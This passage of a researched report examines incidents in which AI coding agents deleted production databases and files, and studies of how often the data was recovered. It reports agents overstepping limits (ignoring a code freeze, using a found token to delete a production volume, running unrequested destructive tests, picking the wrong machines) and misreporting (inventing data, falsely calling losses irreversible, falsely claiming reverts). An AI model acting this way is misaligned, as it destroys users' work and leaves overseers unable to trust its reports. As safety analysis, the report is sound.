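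Agents also write a growing share of routine code changes, and two of these deletions began with such a change. HPE was making a script easier to read, and in May 2023 Microsoft was replacing outdated commands throughout the code of Azure DevOps, its service for software teams. DatacenterDynamics quotes Microsoft's explanation that a typo in this large set of changes made a clean-up job delete a database server instead of a single database. The service was down in southern Brazil for over ten hours. Techzine attributes part of the delay to the different backup settings of the server's 17 databases. A current model may well be less likely than a person to make that typo, but agents can produce far more code than people have time to review.

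Atlassian's script was meant to remove an app, but the service it called could delete entire sites. In a later update, Atlassian (2022) reported that it had reduced the number of services that can delete data and was preparing a delay before the deletion of any site. A similar accident would be worse with an agent that has an administrator's credentials, because it could delete more than its task requires across many more systems, including the ones that hold backups.

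Customers' agents would have played no part in UniSuper's deletion, because the faulty setting was inside Google's own tools. The same is true of a January 2019 fault in which Microsoft's software deleted some customers' databases. The Register's *Forget snowmageddon, it's dropageddon in Azure SQL world* (2019) reported that Microsoft restored the databases from a snapshot but lost five minutes of transactions.

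GitLab's database exports were already failing before the deletion, so they would have been just as useless if an agent had deleted the database. An agent could even have prevented some of the trouble, since it is easy to automate a check every morning that the folder contains a recent, loadable export.

Agents could also make damage easier to diagnose. On 24 December 2012, someone at Amazon mistakenly ran a maintenance process on production data, deleting some of the records that its load balancers used to direct traffic to customers' servers. AWS describes prolonged disruption for the affected customers, and MediaPost reports that the team took several hours to realise data was missing. If an agent had made the same mistake, a harness that records every command would have given the team a list to search, provided that they suspected the agent and the log was stored outside the damaged system.

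## Production databases deleted by agents

In three widely reported cases from 2025 and 2026, an agent deleted a production database and the owner later recovered all or most of the data. Two of the agents had wrongly described the loss as irreversible.

### Replit, July 2025

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app on Replit, which supplied the agent, hosting and database. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) presents his public posts in chronological order. He was delighted with the service until 18 July, when he found that the agent had been covering up bugs with invented data and reports. He then found that it had deleted his database, which, according to Fortune, held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

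According to Lemkin, the agent did this during a code freeze, meaning he had told it to change nothing without his permission. Replit had no setting to enforce a freeze, so the freeze was only an instruction to the model. On 20 July the agent broke the freeze again in their first exchange of the day.

When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had run commands without authorisation and had panicked when its queries came back empty. It said it had destroyed months of work. Lemkin had been building the app for only days, though the contact records may have been older. Slashdot's *Replit Wiped Production Database, Faked Data to Cover Bugs, SaaStr Founder Says* adds that the agent rated the severity of its actions 95 out of 100. The agent also told him a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database.

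On 19 July Lemkin reported that the rollback had worked after all. Fortune wrote that he recovered the data manually, which is consistent with his account if he started the rollback himself.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data, and said that Replit had backups and could restore a whole project with one click. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covered database changes, and questioned whether Lemkin's hastily built test project counted as production. Lemkin hadn't published his prompts or the full sequence of events, so outsiders could not check exactly what he had told the agent.

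Like any full restore, the rollback discarded every change made after the chosen checkpoint. Lemkin also found that the agent had created a database of 4,000 fictional people. Counting rows is a poor way to check a restore when an agent invents records.

Replit began separating development databases from production ones that weekend. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes the feature, then in beta, as giving developers a separate database by default for trying out changes. Each database now also has its own recovery method. When a user returns to a checkpoint, Replit restores the development database together with the code. For production, it offers point-in-time recovery up to 7 days back on its Core plan and 28 on its Pro and Teams plans. Replit warns that restoring a production database doesn't restore the app's code. A user who needs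 both has to restore them to matching versions.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted PocketOS's production database, which Railway hosted. The fullest account of PocketOS's side is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Crane, posted on X the next day.

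According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in staging when it encountered a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, Railway's term for a disk. This required a token to authorise commands to Railway's API (the interface through which programs control the service), and the agent found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed the deletion of production volumes. The agent sent a single command, and Railway's API carried it out without asking for confirmation. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

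When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether staging and production shared the volume.

When Crane wrote his post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. PocketOS was running again by then, but on a three-month-old backup. That Saturday morning, renters had arrived to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Some newer customers had no accounts in the restored database, although the payment processor Stripe was still billing them.

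Railway published its account after the recovery, in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. This account differs from Crane's on several points.

| Question | Crane, the day after | Railway, after the recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Could the token have been narrower? | No, every token had full access | Yes, a token can cover just one project or environment |
| What happened to the backups? | They were on the deleted volume and went with it | They looked unavailable, and separate disaster copies existed off site |
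| What could PocketOS get back? | Data up to three months earlier, as far as he knew | All of it |

Both may be partly right about the token. Railway's narrower tokens limit which systems a program can reach, but they don't appear to limit what it can do there. If PocketOS needed to manage its live service's domains, even a production-only token might have been able to delete the production volume. Only a token limited to domain changes would have been safe, and Crane writes that customers had been asking for that kind of control for years.

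Crane's account of the backups relied on a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion cascaded to the backups and made them look unavailable in Railway's dashboard. Railway also keeps off-site disaster copies for every customer, whether or not the customer has set up backups. Abdelwahab doesn't specify which copy the company restored. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, quotes Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, as saying only that the company maintains both kinds. Railway may have restored PocketOS's data from the off-site copy or from a customer backup that the deletion had hidden but not yet erased.

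Crane announced the recovery on Sunday, about two days after the deletion. Cooper said his team needed 30 minutes once he and Crane had connected. But Crane had alerted him publicly within ten minutes of the deletion and received a reply, so most of the two days went to establishing that a usable copy existed. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* describes the data as restored "apparently in full". PocketOS had meanwhile been operating on its old backup, so it presumably had to merge the weekend's bookings into the recovered database. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) still lists a 30-hour outage and significant data loss, which matches Crane's first post but not the eventual outcome.

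Railway's dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but the older API command that the agent used had no such delay. Railway has since added the 48-hour soft delete to every deletion through the API, and now delays deleting backups too. Crane noticed the loss within minutes, so he could have undone it under the new rule. Forty-eight hours is short for anything that people use less often. If an agent deletes a volume at 16:00 on a Friday and staff next need it on Monday morning, they will be about 17 hours too late to restore it.

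### Supabase and Prisma, July 2026

On 28 July 2026, Claude Code wiped the entire database behind a developer's personal website. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) quotes the developer's short, angry Reddit post, which says this happened within ten minutes of trying the agent. The developer had built the project with what the post calls dumber models, which had never done this.

Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that the developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the production database on Supabase, a service that hosts PostgreSQL databases. The agent had permission to run commands and fix problems by itself while it reworked some of the site's pages.

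The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing a database's structure. It chose `prisma migrate diff`, a harmless-sounding command that compares two versions of that structure. To work out what a project's past migrations produce, Prisma wipes a scratch database, called a shadow database, and replays the migrations there. The agent gave the production database's address as the shadow database, so Prisma wiped production and began rebuilding it from an outdated folder of migrations.

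The reset affected all 22 tables. The site lost its users, reviews, almost 130 entries about software tools and 21 page configurations. Two tables, for blog posts and API keys, disappeared altogether because the old migrations did not include them. The agent then wrote that it had to stop and check for damage, and soon told the developer it had destroyed the database and was to blame.

Backups restored only part of the data. The developer found more elsewhere, but still had to rebuild the site and refill the database. According to the AI Incident Database's summary, the developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content. Antipov doesn't say how old the backups were or where the developer kept them, so it is impossible to tell why they didn't restore everything.

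A soft delete like Railway's would not have helped. In *Production Data Loss*, yura250292 (2026) reported that the same Prisma command emptied a production database on Railway on 22 May, about four weeks after the company extended its waiting period. The command dropped the tables inside the database but left the 50 GB volume in place, so Railway had no deleted volume to restore.

### Copies beyond the agent's reach

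These cases seem to support the rule that data survives when there is a copy the agent cannot delete. The table adds the DataTalks.Club deletion and a case that ended worse. In *Critical Bug Report*, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity describes how an agent running Gemini 3.1 Pro wiped a Supabase database while trying to fix a problem with administrator access. The app was in beta with only a few active clients, and the user had to recover the information by hand.

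| Case | What brought data back | Could the agent have deleted it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | The platform's rollback | Unknown, though the agent claimed that it had | Database recovered |
| PocketOS | Railway's backups | Its command hid the customer's backups, but probably could not touch the off-site copies | All data recovered, according to Railway |
| DataTalks.Club | A snapshot that only AWS could see | Probably not | Database recovered, perhaps without the last day's work |
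| Supabase website | Backups and other sources | Unknown | Partial recovery |
| Antigravity user's app | Manual work | – | Uncertain |

These cases fit the rule that copies survive when the agent can't reach them, but they test it weakly, because the agent may never have tried to delete the copies that survived. A fair test would establish what the agent's credentials could delete before looking at the outcome. PocketOS comes closest, because the token could do nearly anything the customer could and the command did affect the customer's own backups. The Replit case is much weaker evidence, because the survival of the rollback history doesn't show whether the agent could have erased it.

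Similar recoveries have happened outside databases. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that a law professor recovered his files in November only because Dropbox held earlier versions that the agent could not reach.

The owners of PocketOS and DataTalks.Club were lucky to recover their data. Neither had known about the copy it was restored from, and both needed the provider's staff to restore it. Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views, according to Leib, and a customer with a smaller audience might have waited longer for help.

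### Why an agent's word on recovery is poor evidence

Replit's agent had no way to know whether a rollback would work. SaaStr, Lemkin's company, explains that the agent could not consult Replit's internal documentation about backups and rollback. Language models often answer confidently without the facts, and this agent's context was mostly a conversation about a deleted database.

Better documentation would solve only part of the problem. A backup is safest when the agent's credentials cannot reach it, but then the agent usually can't see it either, so its report will tend to omit the copies most likely to have survived. This may be why the PocketOS agent mistakenly described the deletion of a database volume as "the most destructive, irreversible action possible". An agent can also overstate the chance of recovery by promising a restore from a backup that nobody has tested.

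Agents' explanations of their own conduct deserve similar caution. Crane presents the PocketOS agent's message as a written confession to breaking every safety rule it had been given, but the rule it quoted forbids destructive git commands, and a call to Railway's API is not a git command. The agent wrote the message afterwards, when asked why it had done something wrong. The message may be a plausible apology assembled from the instructions in the conversation, and it is weak evidence of what produced the command. The Replit agent's statement that it had panicked is similarly weak evidence.

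An agent can report the damage itself more reliably, because it can query the database and count what is left. On the Supabase website, the agent stopped to check for damage and correctly reported that the data was gone, so the developer could start looking for backups at once.

A false report that recovery is impossible can cause further damage. A Replit user who believes it might spend a day re-entering customer records by hand. If the user then discovers the rollback, using it will discard that day's work. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a statement instead of relying on it.

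The provider's dashboard is more reliable than the agent's message, but it was also misleading in these cases. PocketOS's backups looked unavailable there, and Grigorev could not find his snapshot in the AWS console. Both had to find out from the provider's staff whether their data could be recovered. It is probably safest to stop all writes to the damaged system and ask the provider's staff before trying to repair anything.

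### Permissions and platform design

Many engineers argue that the model is the wrong thing to blame. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Madden (2026) argues on behalf of Prisma that these deletions are failures of tools rather than of agents. The post advertises a new version of Prisma, but Madden also admits that older versions suggested a command that wipes the whole database whenever it got into a state they could not manage. Some database tools also respond to a blocked command by printing the option that overrides the block, and an agent trying to finish its task will often use it. Madden cites a case in which a request to change one field ended with 87 dropped tables because a settings file pointed to production.

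People also make this mistake. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, azarapersi, a Railway user, describes running the Prisma command with the production address in the wrong place. In *Production PostgreSQL data wiped*, yousefnijim reports the same mistake with a database of 37 tables. Agents may have written some of these commands. For instance, bushmasterhtps doesn't specify who ran the one in *Production Postgres tables missing after Prisma shadow DB command*. But the tool is dangerous whoever uses it, because it erases a live database without a confirmation prompt when someone pastes an address into the wrong field.

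An agent's access matters as much as the command it runs. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe*, the company's account of its own accident, found that the agent had taken the production database's address from a settings file in its working folder and had never looked for production credentials. Without that file, the same command would have reached a local database and done no damage.

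This defence of the model works well for Wisp and fairly well for the Supabase website, whose developer had given the agent production access. It works less well for PocketOS, where the agent searched for a key that nobody had given it for the task, then used it based on a guess. Abdelwahab, whose company had an obvious interest in blaming the customer's agent, is right that nobody had told it to delete anything. Replit's agent acted against an explicit instruction. In both cases, tighter permissions would have limited the damage, but a model that stopped to ask would have done so too.

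The argument from design is stronger for recovery. At Railway, a deletion made in the dashboard could be reversed for 48 hours, while the same deletion made through the API took effect immediately. The model had no influence over that difference.

The new version, Prisma 8, has no shadow database and no reset command. An earlier release already refused the most destructive commands from agents it detected until a person consented. That did not prevent the July deletion, perhaps because the project used an older version or because the check did not cover a command meant for comparisons. Madden concedes that no tool can stop a program that has the database's credentials from connecting directly and running any command. Prisma therefore plans a service that will run migrations for customers and take a backup immediately before each one, so that the agent needs only a token to request migrations.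 The backup will be independent of the agent only if that token cannot also delete it.

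## Files and finished work deleted by agents

PocketOS and DataTalks.Club recovered their databases because Railway and AWS had kept copies that the owners didn't know about. A laptop or an office file server usually has no provider keeping such copies, so if its owner never set up a backup, there may be no second copy.

### The home-directory deletions of July 2026

In July 2026, users of OpenAI's new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, began reporting that it had deleted their files. The best-known report came from Matt Shumer, an AI investor who was running Codex in a high-autonomy mode called Ultra. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, a second agent reviewing the work got the value of `$HOME` wrong during a clean-up and ran `rm -rf /Users/mattsdevbox`. On a Mac, that path is the user's home directory, which holds their documents, projects and settings. The `-r` option includes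 every subfolder, and `-f` skips confirmation prompts. Shumer stopped the command partway, but eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* quotes him as saying it had removed "almost ALL" of his files. It is unclear how many he recovered.

`HOME` is an environment variable that programs read to find the user's home directory. Developers sometimes point it at a temporary folder so that a program under test doesn't touch their real settings. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex at OpenAI, explaining that the model tried to change `HOME` to set up a temporary directory, then mistakenly deleted the real home directory. This could happen if the agent sets `HOME` to `/tmp/test` in one command and cleans up with `rm -rf "$HOME"` in a later one. If the harness starts a new shell for each command, the change is lost by then, and `$HOME` refers to the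 real home directory again.

Sottiaux found that these deletions happened most often when users had given Codex full access, with no sandbox and no automatic review of risky commands. Vaughan writes in *The Agentic Blast Radius* that the default sandbox lets Codex write only inside the project folder, so the operating system would have blocked it from deleting the rest of the home directory.

A sandbox of this kind does not protect the project itself. Vaughan also describes a case from April in which an agent decided that its rewrite of a program was complete enough that it could delete the old version. The automatic reviewer approved the `rm -rf` command, and the user lost the whole project.

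The problem with full access also predates GPT-5.6. In the forum post *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* (2026), a user in Australia reported that their project appeared empty while they were working with GPT-5.4 in March, and that files had also disappeared from the desktop and several other project folders. The post is the only source for this account.

### A database emptied by tests that nobody requested

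Bruno Lemos, a Brazilian developer, lost the contents of a production database to the same model. eWeek describes a screenshot in which the agent wrote that it "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests", which cleared the tables. Integration tests check that the parts of a program work together. They often use a real database and empty it first, so each run starts from the same state. DigitalOcean and GitHub had both lost databases this way without any AI, after someone connected the tests to production. According to Vaughan, Lemos's agent ran the tests without being asked.

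*Directory Change Triggered Failure* reports that Lemos was also using full-access mode. But Sottiaux's explanation doesn't fit his case, because the agent ran a test suite and didn't confuse one folder with another. A filter for dangerous `rm` commands would have let the tests through. The default sandbox might have stopped them, since Vaughan says it also blocks network access, which the tests would need to reach a database on another machine. A separate password for the test database would have been a more reliable safeguard.

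It is unclear whether Lemos recovered his data. A third developer, Joey Kudish, reported that Sol had deleted files it should have left alone. He restored them from backups but still thought the model needed to be "toned down".

### The warnings in the system card

OpenAI had described similar behaviour before these reports. Vaughan writes that a June preview system card (a document about a model's tests and risks) included three incidents from internal use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, summarises each incident.

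In one of them, a user authorised the deletion of three virtual machines (computers simulated in software), numbered 1, 2 and 3. Sol could not find those names where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking. It killed running processes and forcibly removed git worktrees. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on machine 6, which git cannot restore, might be gone. It stopped after the user objected. Because the user had already approved a deletion, a confirmation prompt would have helped only if it listed the machines and the user read the numbers.

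OpenAI rates deleting cloud data without approval as severity 3 on a scale from 0 to 4, a level it defines as behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to. Sol took such actions more often than GPT-5.5 in simulated internal use, though still rarely. OpenAI attributes much of its agents' misbehaviour to eagerness to finish the task and to assuming that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed. Users can't easily prevent this with instructions, because someone who asks an agent to delete machines 1 to 3 is unlikely to think of adding that it should keep machine 5.

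The card also includes a test of whether a model can finish a task without overwriting other changes in the same workspace. For avoiding overwrites, Sol scored 0.83, GPT-5.5 scored 0.88, and Luna, the smallest model in Sol's family, scored 0.73. OpenAI had given earlier models extra cautious instructions, but it trained GPT-5.6 to work without them. The researchers inserted conflicting changes to make the test hard, so the scores don't show how often Sol overwrites real work. The test also measures a different mistake from deleting a home directory.

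OpenAI advises users to supervise coding agents, particularly on long tasks. However, a fast command can do damage before the user stops it. Shumer was watching closely enough to interrupt the deletion, but he still lost most of his files.

### What OpenAI changed

According to Vaughan, OpenAI released a Codex update on 16 July that recognised more forms of forced `rm` command and explained more clearly why they were blocked. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI knew of "a handful" of cases and accepted that they shouldn't happen even without a sandbox. The company promised further safeguards and began steering users towards safer permission settings.

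Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* lists three more changes made in August: an instruction not to reuse system variables such as `HOME`, stronger automatic checks on risky deletions, and additional safety training. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) adds that Codex now verifies the target of a deletion command before running it.

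These measures address the home-directory mistake, but they are all preventive and do little about other kinds of damage. In one person's bug report, *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, the Codex user lasertiger said the newer GPT-6 Sol had wrecked a Linux server after being asked to reboot it. According to the user, the agent damaged systemd, the program that starts the server's other services, at a cost of more than $10,000.

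### Links and paths that lead to the wrong folder

A command can also delete the wrong files when one folder has two paths. On Windows, a junction looks like a folder but points to another folder. If `test\prices` is a junction to `live\prices`, removing only the junction leaves the live files alone, but a program that treats it as an ordinary folder deletes everything in `live\prices`.

TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* reports that Claude Code deleted 48,218 files from a developer's live project in 103 seconds. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent was repairing software that analyses historical stock-options data, and most of its tasks went well. But while rebuilding a test environment, it followed junctions, which are links between folders, into the live files. These links made the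 test environment part of production, though the developer thought of it as separate.

The deletion also corrupted git's object store, so the developer couldn't recover the project's history. Commenters on Reddit criticised the developer for having no remote backup. SC Media UK drew on TechRadar, which drew on a Reddit post that its author has since deleted, so both articles rest on one person's account.

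Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes a similar confusion in August. A Reddit user had asked the agent to back up a Windows computer. The agent was using a Unix-style shell, in which `/c/Users/harih/` means `C:\Users\harih\`, the user's profile folder. It apparently mistook `/c/Users/harih/` for a backup it had created in the wrong place, and ran `rm -rf` on it. It then apologized for what it called a typo.

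The user wrote that the agent had wiped the whole drive, but the command covers only the profile folder. This case is also known only from a single post, and it is unclear whether the user recovered anything. People who ask for a backup may well have no other recent copy, and a new one saved inside the profile would have been deleted too. In both Windows cases, the agent could have avoided the mistake by looking up the folder's real location before deleting it.

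### Why recycle bins and synchronised folders often fail

When a person deletes a file in Windows Explorer or the Mac's Finder, the program normally moves it to the recycle bin or Trash. A command such as `rm` skips this step. eWeek points out that `rm -rf` therefore deletes files permanently. On a Mac, the Trash is a folder inside the home directory, so a command that deletes the home directory may also delete the files already in the Trash. Files on a shared office server usually bypass the user's recycle bin even when a person deletes them by hand.

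Undelete programs sometimes recover deleted files, because deletion at first removes only the record of where a file is stored. They work poorly on most modern solid-state drives, because the operating system reports the freed space to the drive, which may erase it soon afterwards.

A folder synchronised with a service such as Dropbox or OneDrive behaves much like a database replica. If an agent deletes a file on one computer, the synchronisation program deletes the online copy and then the copies on the user's other computers. The user can get the file back only if the service uses soft delete.

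In November, Dropbox restored files that Claude had deleted after a law professor asked it to renumber pages. The files included a year of Constitutional Law lecture notes and his current syllabus. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* identifies him as William Baude of the University of Chicago.

The same service may not recover other users' files. Programmers often keep code outside synchronised folders, because building a program can create and delete thousands of small files. An agent that can control the user's browser might also be able to empty the service's bin. A backup drive that the user unplugs between backups avoids these problems.

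### The lost season of *The Challenge*

In October 2026 the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed a season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* because the finished edit had been deleted. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) summarises the original report in the newspaper *Aftonbladet*, whose unnamed sources said that the production company had given an AI agent access to the server and that the agent had deleted the whole project and many hundreds of days of work. TV4 confirmed a "technical breakdown" but said it knew nothing about AI being involved.

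TV4 later rejected the AI explanation. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that the broadcaster's investigation found human error and no AI involvement, and that its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, said a backup had failed. *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, from Tom's Hardware, quotes TV4 as blaming "the human factor". TV4 had a reason to play down the accident, but human error and a failed backup also reflect badly on it. Without a record of the commands run on the server, outsiders can't tell which version is right.

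News outlets handled this uncertainty differently. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) left the question open on the first day. Prada's *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season* (2026) gave TV4's explanation under the headline, but the article stated as fact that the agent deleted the season. Someone counting AI accidents from news stories could easily include this one by mistake.

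The recovery problem is the same whoever deleted the edit. The raw footage survived, but editors have to cut the season again. The premiere moved from 22 November into 2027, a delay of at least 40 days. An editing project mostly records which pieces of footage to use and in what order, and its files are usually tiny compared with the footage. A second copy of just those files would probably have cost little to store and saved much of the work.

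### How well supported the accounts are

| Case | Who vouches for it | What came back | What stayed lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shumer's Mac | One person's post, though OpenAI confirmed the type of fault | Unclear | Unclear |
| Lemos's database | One person's post, with a screenshot | Unclear | Unclear |
| Kudish's files | One person's post | Files, from backups | No loss reported |
| The wrong virtual machines | OpenAI, from its internal monitoring | Unclear | Perhaps uncommitted work on one machine |
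| 48,218 project files | One Reddit post, since deleted | Unclear | The git history |
| The Windows profile folder | One Reddit post | Unclear | Unclear |
| Baude's lecture notes | Baude's own public account | Notes and syllabus, from Dropbox | No loss reported |
| *The Challenge* | TV4 confirms the loss but denies that AI caused it | Nothing, though the raw footage survived | The finished edit |

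Files in cases marked "unclear" may not be lost for good, because people tend to post in the first hours after a deletion, when they know what has disappeared but haven't finished looking for copies. Crane's first post about PocketOS, for example, described a loss that Railway reversed a day later.

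## What field reports and usage data show

Researchers have collected hundreds of public reports and classified the outcomes, because individual accounts of deleted files and databases don't show how often people get their data back. These collections describe what users lost, but not how many agent runs caused no trouble. OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures from the use of their own models. The companies know how many tasks or actions these figures cover, but the figures include almost nothing about recovery.

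### Outcomes in 290 reports of misused files

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports from February 2024 to March 2026 of agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issues, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a public database of software vulnerabilities. They excluded duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

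The researchers classified 158 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as exploits (demonstrated attacks) and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated effect. They coded 100 reports by hand to develop their categories. An agent then labelled all 290, and they reviewed its labels. The figures on recovery cover only the incidents and exploits for which the researchers could tell whether recovery was possible.

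| Outcome | Share | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to recover | 31% | `git checkout` brings the file back |
| Recoverable with substantial effort | 29% | The user restores from a backup |
| Partly lost | 17% | The user had not yet committed the latest work |
| Totally lost | 23% | Personal files had no backup |

About 60% of these users could therefore have recovered everything, though some may not have done so. The other 40% may include some leaks of passwords and other secrets. Backups would not have helped with such leaks, which made up 17% of the incidents and exploits.

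The true share of unrecoverable harm could also be quite different because some outcomes are unknown. If the outcome was clear in half of the 207 incidents and exploits, for example, the 40% would be 20% of the total, and the true share could be anywhere from 20% to 70%.

In 42% of the reports, the harm extended beyond the project folder to system files, personal files or secrets, which the project's git history doesn't cover. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was clear, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. Most users (83%) noticed the harm at once, while 10% noticed later and 8% remained unaware. The true share of damage that users notice at once is probably lower, because people can't report damage they haven't noticed. The cases with unaware users were known only because security specialists had reported them.

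### What happens when users try to recover

Hapuarachchi instead looked for reports of people using a recovery mechanism. The study covers 26 coding harnesses, 12 runtimes that keep agents running for long periods and 12 research prototypes, with evidence up to 9 November 2026. It records the strongest public evidence for each of eight mechanisms in each system. That evidence ranges from a mention in the documentation to an identifiable person's report of real use. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra independently coded all 50 systems. A blind procedure settled their disagreements, and Hapuarachchi then checked every final label.

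Of the 128 reports of real use, 19 described a full recovery, 54 a partial one and 45 a failure, while 10 were unclear. The results varied by mechanism:

| Mechanism | Reports of real use | Full recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Resuming from a checkpoint | 27 | 1 |
| Rollback or undo | 15 | 1 |
| Human approval or interruption | 22 | 7 |
| Logs of what the agent did | 25 | 7 |
| Retries, validation checks and sandboxes | 39 | 3 |
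| Compensation for outside effects | 0 | – |

Each of the 128 results represents one pairing of a system with a mechanism, so a harness with millions of users counts the same as an obscure one. The figure for rollback means the study found reports of its real use in 15 systems, and only one system's report described a full recovery. Outcomes were hard to judge, and in 35 cases the two models agreed that someone had really used the mechanism but disagreed about the result.

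Many of the failures did not involve deleted data. In typical checkpoint reports, users could resume a session only after removing stale lock files by hand, or the session resumed without its settings. These problems are annoying but much less serious than losing a database.

Two of the undo cases did affect users' work. A user of Aider, an open-source coding agent, ran its `/undo` command to remove a bad edit and lost their own uncommitted work too. Waghmare and Sufi produced the same failure in their tests.

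A user of Kilo Code, another coding agent, found that its revert function undid the main agent's edits but not those of its sub-agents, the helpers it assigns parts of a task to. This can leave a project in a state it was never in before the revert. If the main agent renames a function and its sub-agents update the 30 files that use it, reverting only the main agent's edit leaves those files calling the function by a name it no longer has.

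Logs were the only mechanism with no outright failures. They helped users find out what had happened and repair it by hand.

### Data loss among wider safety failures

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) started with 16,586 GitHub issues about 13 models and coding tools, including Claude Code. Votes by three language models narrowed these to 789 possible safety failures, and human reviewers confirmed 547. They found destructive operations in 134 incidents and data loss in 170. An incident could have several labels, so these groups may overlap.

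The study doesn't show how much of this data was recovered, because it defines a destructive operation as an irreversible command that permanently deletes something. In one example, an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code, destroying 23 days of work. Git could have restored that code if the developer had committed it.

Its severity scores have a similar problem. The reviewers rated 326 incidents high or critical, but this figure combines "critical" incidents, which means immediate and irreversible harm, with "high" ones, which include severe failures that people can repair with a lot of manual work. One critical incident involved no lost data. An agent had set up an oversized cloud database for a small dataset, and the developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill.

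The study also found 86 incidents in which an agent claimed to have done something without evidence that it had. In one, a developer told the agent not to modify existing code, but it changed a configuration file. It then falsely reported that it had reverted the change, and the system failed to start. Such false reports can hinder recovery, because a user who thinks a repair is complete may not look for a backup until the last clean copy has expired.

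*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 public disclosures about AI agents, ranging from accidents to security researchers' demonstrations. Of the 92 failures that happened without an attacker, 87 (95%) harmed someone. People rarely publish near misses, so that percentage can't be applied to such failures in general. The registry has a field for whether harm was reversible, but too few sources mentioned this for the researchers to analyse it.

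### Why these shares are not failure rates

Public reports don't include the number of attempts, so researchers can't calculate a failure rate from them. Zhong and colleagues found 97 reports about Claude Code and 37 about Cursor, but these counts don't show which tool is more likely to destroy a file. Claude Code may have had more users, or its users may have been more likely to report problems on GitHub, where researchers can easily find them.

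People also report some outcomes more readily than others, and quick repairs seldom become public. Suppose people are *r* times as likely to report unrecoverable harm as harm they can repair. Then:

**true odds of unrecoverable harm = reported odds ÷ *r***

In the study by Zhong and colleagues, the reported odds are 40 to 60, or about 0.67. The true share then depends heavily on *r*:

| How much likelier people are to report unrecoverable harm | True share of harm that is unrecoverable |
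|---|---|
| Half as likely | 57% |
| Equally likely | 40% |
| 3 times as likely | 18% |
| 10 times as likely | 6% |

Nobody seems to have measured *r*. It is probably above 1, but it could be lower if many losses go unnoticed or companies don't disclose them. Hapuarachchi's outcomes rest mostly on GitHub issues, so they have the same problem.

Kumar and colleagues show how misleading the mix of sources can be. Among their records of generative AI systems that took an action, 54% of those with fully autonomous agents involved real harm, compared with 8% of those where a person had to approve important steps. This gap is weaker evidence for approval prompts than it looks, because 23 of the 25 records in the approval group came from security researchers who had disclosed or demonstrated a flaw, usually without harming anyone. When Kumar and colleagues reweighted the full registry to give each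 level of autonomy the same mix of sources, the shares involving real harm ranged only from 34% to 45% and did not rise steadily with autonomy.

Aviation safety reports have the same limitation. NASA, which has collected them through a voluntary system for decades, warns that they can't be used to estimate how often problems occur. Such reports are still useful for finding causes. A single report of an unescaped tilde deleting a home directory is enough for a developer to start working on a fix.

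### OpenAI's simulated deployments

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that replayed past work instead of relying on volunteers. The test used 54,218 tasks from the company's own use of Codex. OpenAI kept each conversation unchanged up to the final turn, then had GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each produce a new version of that turn. Another model simulated the tools' responses, so the commands couldn't damage real systems. A monitor then looked for misaligned behaviour and graded its severity from 0 to 4.

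| Result | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
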